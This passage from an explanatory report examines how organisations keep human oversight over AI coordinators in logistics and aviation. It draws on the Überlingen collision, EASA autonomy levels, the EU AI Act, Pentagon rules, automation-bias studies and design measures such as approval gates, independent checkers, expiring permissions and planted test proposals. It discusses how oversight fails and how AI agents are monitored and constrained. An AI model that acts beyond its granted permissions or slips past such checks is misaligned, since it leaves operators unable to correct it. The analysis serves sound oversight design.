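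Überlingen is therefore evidence against always giving a person the final decision. The safer rule gave a narrow machine precedence over a human controller, though only for one kind of manoeuvre and for less than a minute. An agency that adds a general AI to its logistics needs similar rules of precedence. Suppose the AI sends trucks over a bridge, a sensor signals that the bridge is overloaded, and a dispatcher phones the drivers to hurry. The agency should already have decided that the sensor's stop signal overrides both the AI and the dispatcher, and who can reopen the bridge.

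### Europe's levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how it shares work with people. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024, defines three levels, each with two parts. EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for software that collects and analyses information without any link to a decision. The levels correspond only roughly to the four grades of authority, from advising to acting alone:

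| EASA level | Division of work | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | AI supplies information (1A) or helps with a decision (1B); a person decides and acts | Advises |
| 2A and 2B | AI can choose and carry out actions; a person oversees it and can override it at any time | Acts after approval, or acts unless vetoed |
| 3A | AI decides and acts; a person monitors it remotely | Acts unless vetoed, or nearly alone |
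| 3B | AI decides and acts without supervision | Acts alone |

At Level 2, either a person makes each decision and the software carries it out, or the software makes the decisions under the person's oversight. If the person is busy, the software stops in the first arrangement but continues in the second. A buyer who knows only that a coordinator is "Level 2" therefore doesn't know whether it will keep working when nobody responds.

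At Level 2, the person remains accountable for the operation. This is fair if the person can follow what the software is doing, but much less fair if the software acts faster than anyone could check. EASA's 2026 paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong. It also acknowledges that accountability at Level 3 needs separate thought.

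EASA assesses the danger of a failure separately from the AI's level of autonomy. The amount of evidence its 2024 guidance requires depends partly on how critical the software is, and at first EASA will accept machine learning only outside the most critical categories. An AI that only gives advice can be in a critical category, because bad advice about the distance between aircraft could cause a collision, while an AI that orders meals for flights could act alone without endangering anyone.

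These documents were written mainly for systems that learn one job from labelled examples, so they fit a general coordinator poorly. EASA asks for a declared operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and evidence that the training data represent it. But the reason to buy a general AI is that it can handle events no one listed in advance. One solution would be to define its domain by what it may do and leave the range of events open. For example, it could read any message but only propose changes to departure times.

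EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of the guidance, which it opened for comment in June. The draft covers Level 3, learning by trial and error, and logic-based systems. Large language models were still on the agenda of a September conference as an emerging technology. EASA published its first formal rule proposal in November 2025, the first of two stages according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal deals with AI assistance and human-AI teams, so rules for unsupervised AI are further away.

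### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

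Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. A coordinator that acts without waiting for approval could comply if a trained person can follow its work and stop it in time. How much time that person has depends on the task. A mistaken order for packing tape, for example, can be corrected a few hours later.

The duty wouldn't apply to much logistics software, because it isn't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes safety components in road traffic management, but not ordinary route planning. It also includes software that assigns work to people based on their behaviour or personal traits. A coordinator that chooses the nearest free driver probably wouldn't be on the list, but one that favours drivers with good records might be. Under the Act, a system's classification depends mostly on its supplier's intended purpose, which is hard to apply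 when a general AI can do both tasks. A company that uses a general product for a high-risk purpose can become subject to the supplier's duties.

The Act applies to aviation only indirectly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by a group of older safety laws, including civil aviation law, and Article 14 isn't one of them. The Council of the European Union (2026) explains that these systems follow their own sector's rules, which should eventually include matching requirements.

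Article 108 links the Act to aviation by requiring the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component. A correction in July 2026 extended this obligation to seven more articles of the civil aviation law, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a web page about the change. The Commission must consider the requirements but need not copy them, so the strength of human oversight in European aviation will depend on the rules that result from EASA's proposal.

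The Act exempts systems to the extent that they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same coordinator to an army and a supermarket chain, only the army's use is exempt. The exemption is harder to apply when a relief agency shares an army's coordinator during a flood, because one plan then serves both.

The July amendment also postponed the main duties. For stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) lists both dates for the transport industry. A European logistics company could therefore install a coordinator today and run it for a year before Article 14 applied to it, if it ever did. By then, its dispatchers might already have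 formed the habits the article is meant to prevent.

### American military rules

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing, training and, for some kinds of weapon, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. It does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often read it that way.

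It covers weapons, so most logistics software is outside it. A program that moves fuel, for example, doesn't select or attack targets. But supply decisions still affect the fighting. If a coordinator sends the last 40 missiles to one base, commanders at another can't use them, and no one has had to exercise judgement over the use of force. The planning tools in the DASH experiments are similar because they recommend attacks but leave the firing to others.

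Congress took a first step towards rules for more general systems in the defence act for 2026, which instructed the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, by April 2026. The senior civilian and military leaders running the committee would study where the technology is heading and propose how the department should adopt, govern and oversee it. Congress asked for a report by the end of January 2027. The committee is the closest American military counterpart to EASA's work on Level 3, but it prepares policy and doesn't limit what any unit may install in the meantime.

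Suppliers can also try to set limits through their contracts, and one attempt led to a public dispute. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and argued that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic replied that the models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

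In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order, which kept the company out of Pentagon contracts while the case continued.

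Neither restriction would have stopped Claude from planning fuel deliveries. But the dispute shows that a military can lose the model coordinating its logistics for reasons unrelated to how well it works. The Pentagon had allowed six months to replace Claude, and within days US Central Command was using it in the war with Iran. An organisation that can't manage without one supplier's model is in a weak position to enforce its own rules on that supplier, or to switch the model off when it misbehaves.

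### Can people supervise a machine that is usually right?

All these rules assume that a person can notice a mistake and correct it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this gets harder as machines improve. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be harder. The operator gets little practice but has to take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people can't effectively watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

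Invented figures show how an improvement in the software can be wasted. Suppose a dispatcher reviews 20,000 proposals a year:

| | Older software | Newer software |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 100 | 20 |
| Share the dispatcher catches | 90% | 30% |
| Bad proposals that get through | 10 | 14 |

The newer software makes a fifth as many mistakes, but more of them reach the trucks because the dispatcher has come to trust it. Even a diligent dispatcher who sees only one bad proposal in 1,000 has very little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

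Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured reliance on AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make dispatchers trust AI more without making them better at spotting errors. But knowledge of AI wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, not officers with years of practice.

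A newer trial suggests that trained professionals are vulnerable too. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six medical cases, with a language model's advice on each. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but many evidently relied on it. A good coordinator would be wrong far less often than half the time, so it would do less damage overall, but people would also have fewer reminders to check its advice.

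People may also lose the skill they need to check an AI's work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, doctors found at least one growth in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. But the result fits Bainbridge's argument. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that people in the aviation industry also worry about losing their knowledge and abilities if AI takes over their tasks.

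Even a skilled and alert person can't review a proposal properly without enough time. Suppose a ship leaves at 18:00 and changing its cargo takes 40 minutes. If the coordinator proposes a change at 17:15, the supply officer has five minutes to check it, even if the software spent hours preparing it. Designers can give the officer more time by having the system show its provisional plan at 16:00, when it is still easy to change.

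The designers also have to decide what happens if time runs out before anyone responds. An approval gate normally keeps everything as it is, which is safe for a truck in a depot but not for the aircraft over Überlingen, which were already on a collision course. Where waiting is dangerous, the software needs a safe action that people have approved long before the emergency and that it may take without further permission.

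### When a gate is worth having

An approval gate costs money and time, so an organisation can't put one on every decision. A rough formula helps to choose. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is bad, *q* the share of bad proposals that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a bad one that gets through, and *W* the cost of the review, including the delay. The gate is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *W*.

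If *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%, the gate saves an average of 20 cents on an order of packing tape with a possible loss of $40, so a $5 review is a waste. On a ship charter with a possible loss of $300,000, it saves an average of $1,500, which justifies a $200 review. But if the reviewer has stopped checking properly and catches only 2% of the errors, the gate on the charter saves an average of $60, less than the review costs. The formula leaves out harm that can't be measured in money, such as deaths, for which an organisation would want stricter limits.

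Of these values, managers are least likely to know *q*, but they can measure it. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images their staff inspect. A supply office could likewise plant a few bad proposals among the real ones each week and block them from taking effect. This would show whether anyone is checking and make errors common enough for people to keep expecting them. If people began to catch fewer of the planted proposals, the office would also have a reason to send them fewer options, which would help protect them from receiving thousands they have no time to read.

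### Making mistakes smaller

Permissions enforced by software can limit the damage when the gate fails. Besides barring the coordinator for the 200 generators from cancelling orders, the agency could set the coordinator's permissions to expire on the Saturday after the delivery, so that it doesn't keep its access to the depot if everyone forgets about it.

An independent checker can catch some errors before a person has to, and EASA's 2026 paper gives companies a reason to use one. Under the paper, an AI tool may not need its own formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on it without such a check. A language model that drafts a refuelling schedule could therefore face lighter demands if a conventional program verified every flight time and fuel load. The checker has to be separate from the coordinator, unlike the manager that supervised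 Claudius, which ran on the same model as Claudius. It also needs to see the original messages as well as the coordinator's version of them.

A plan checker also needs a way to stop the action, because objections sent to an unread inbox are useless. More than two minutes before the Überlingen collision, a warning alerted a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, to the danger. He tried to phone Zurich but couldn't get through, because technicians had switched off the main telephone system and the backup was faulty.

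The relief agency can make some actions easy to undo. For example, it could send one truck over a new route and release the other 19 once that truck arrives. If the coordinator has misread the date of a bridge closure, one truck is stuck instead of 20. If the route takes two hours, this delays most of the generators by two hours, so the agency might do it on Wednesday but not on Friday afternoon. Refundable bookings and orders that suppliers will hold until evening also reduce *L* in the formula.

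### Taking over by hand

A manual fallback depends on the people and equipment that remain. The Zurich controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens and also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport. Maintenance had put the radar system into a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert, which would have appeared two and a half minutes before the collision. Nobody had told him that the alert was missing, and nothing on the screen showed it. Other qualified staff were in the room to help with the maintenance, but he didn't know what their jobs were.

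BFU recommended that at least two controllers stay on duty, that workstations show when the conflict alert is unavailable, and that its alarm keep sounding until somebody responds. All three recommendations suit a logistics office. If the coordinator loses its connection to the fuel records, dispatchers should see this at once, and enough of them should be on shift to do the fuel planning themselves. An office that has cut its staff from ten to two because the software works well no longer has a manual fallback, even if its emergency plan calls for one.

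The handover takes time. Suppose a dispatcher needs 20 minutes to understand where all the trucks are, and some trucks need new orders every 15. If the coordinator stops immediately, those drivers will be waiting for orders before the dispatcher is ready to give them. The coordinator should leave a plan that is safe to follow for at least 20 minutes. Mallard, the experimental air traffic agent, similarly moves aircraft to unoccupied altitudes before calling a controller. The coordinator should also hand over a list of unfinished actions, including promises it has made to suppliers, and remain responsible until the dispatcher acknowledges taking charge, much as the European collision rule requires of controllers.

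Offices can only find out how long this takes by practising. Working one shift a month without the coordinator would maintain dispatchers' skills and show which records they can no longer read without it. That shift would be slower and probably more expensive. Managers will be tempted to cancel the exercise in busy weeks, when they would learn the most from it.

### Completing a task and governing

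The leaders of the main AI companies disagreed publicly in November 2026 about how far delegation should go. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases it should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

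Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All three companies sell AI that acts for its users, so each has an interest in making delegation sound safe.

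Amodei's distinction explains why few people object when a collision warning system takes precedence. The system performs one manoeuvre towards a goal that everyone on board shares. A self-driving car is similar, because the passenger chooses the destination. But a coordinator can move from one side of the distinction to the other without any change in its software. It is completing a task when it finds a way around a flooded road, but if only 150 of the 200 generators arrive and it decides which clinics go without, it is making the kind of choice for which people expect to hold an official responsible.

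The relief agency could separate the two by having its officials rank the clinics before the trucks leave and letting the coordinator plan deliveries within that ranking. This would cover most shortages, but not one at a clinic that nobody had heard of on Monday and that is sheltering 300 people by Thursday. The coordinator might be the first to read the message about that clinic, and should then ask an official where to rank it.
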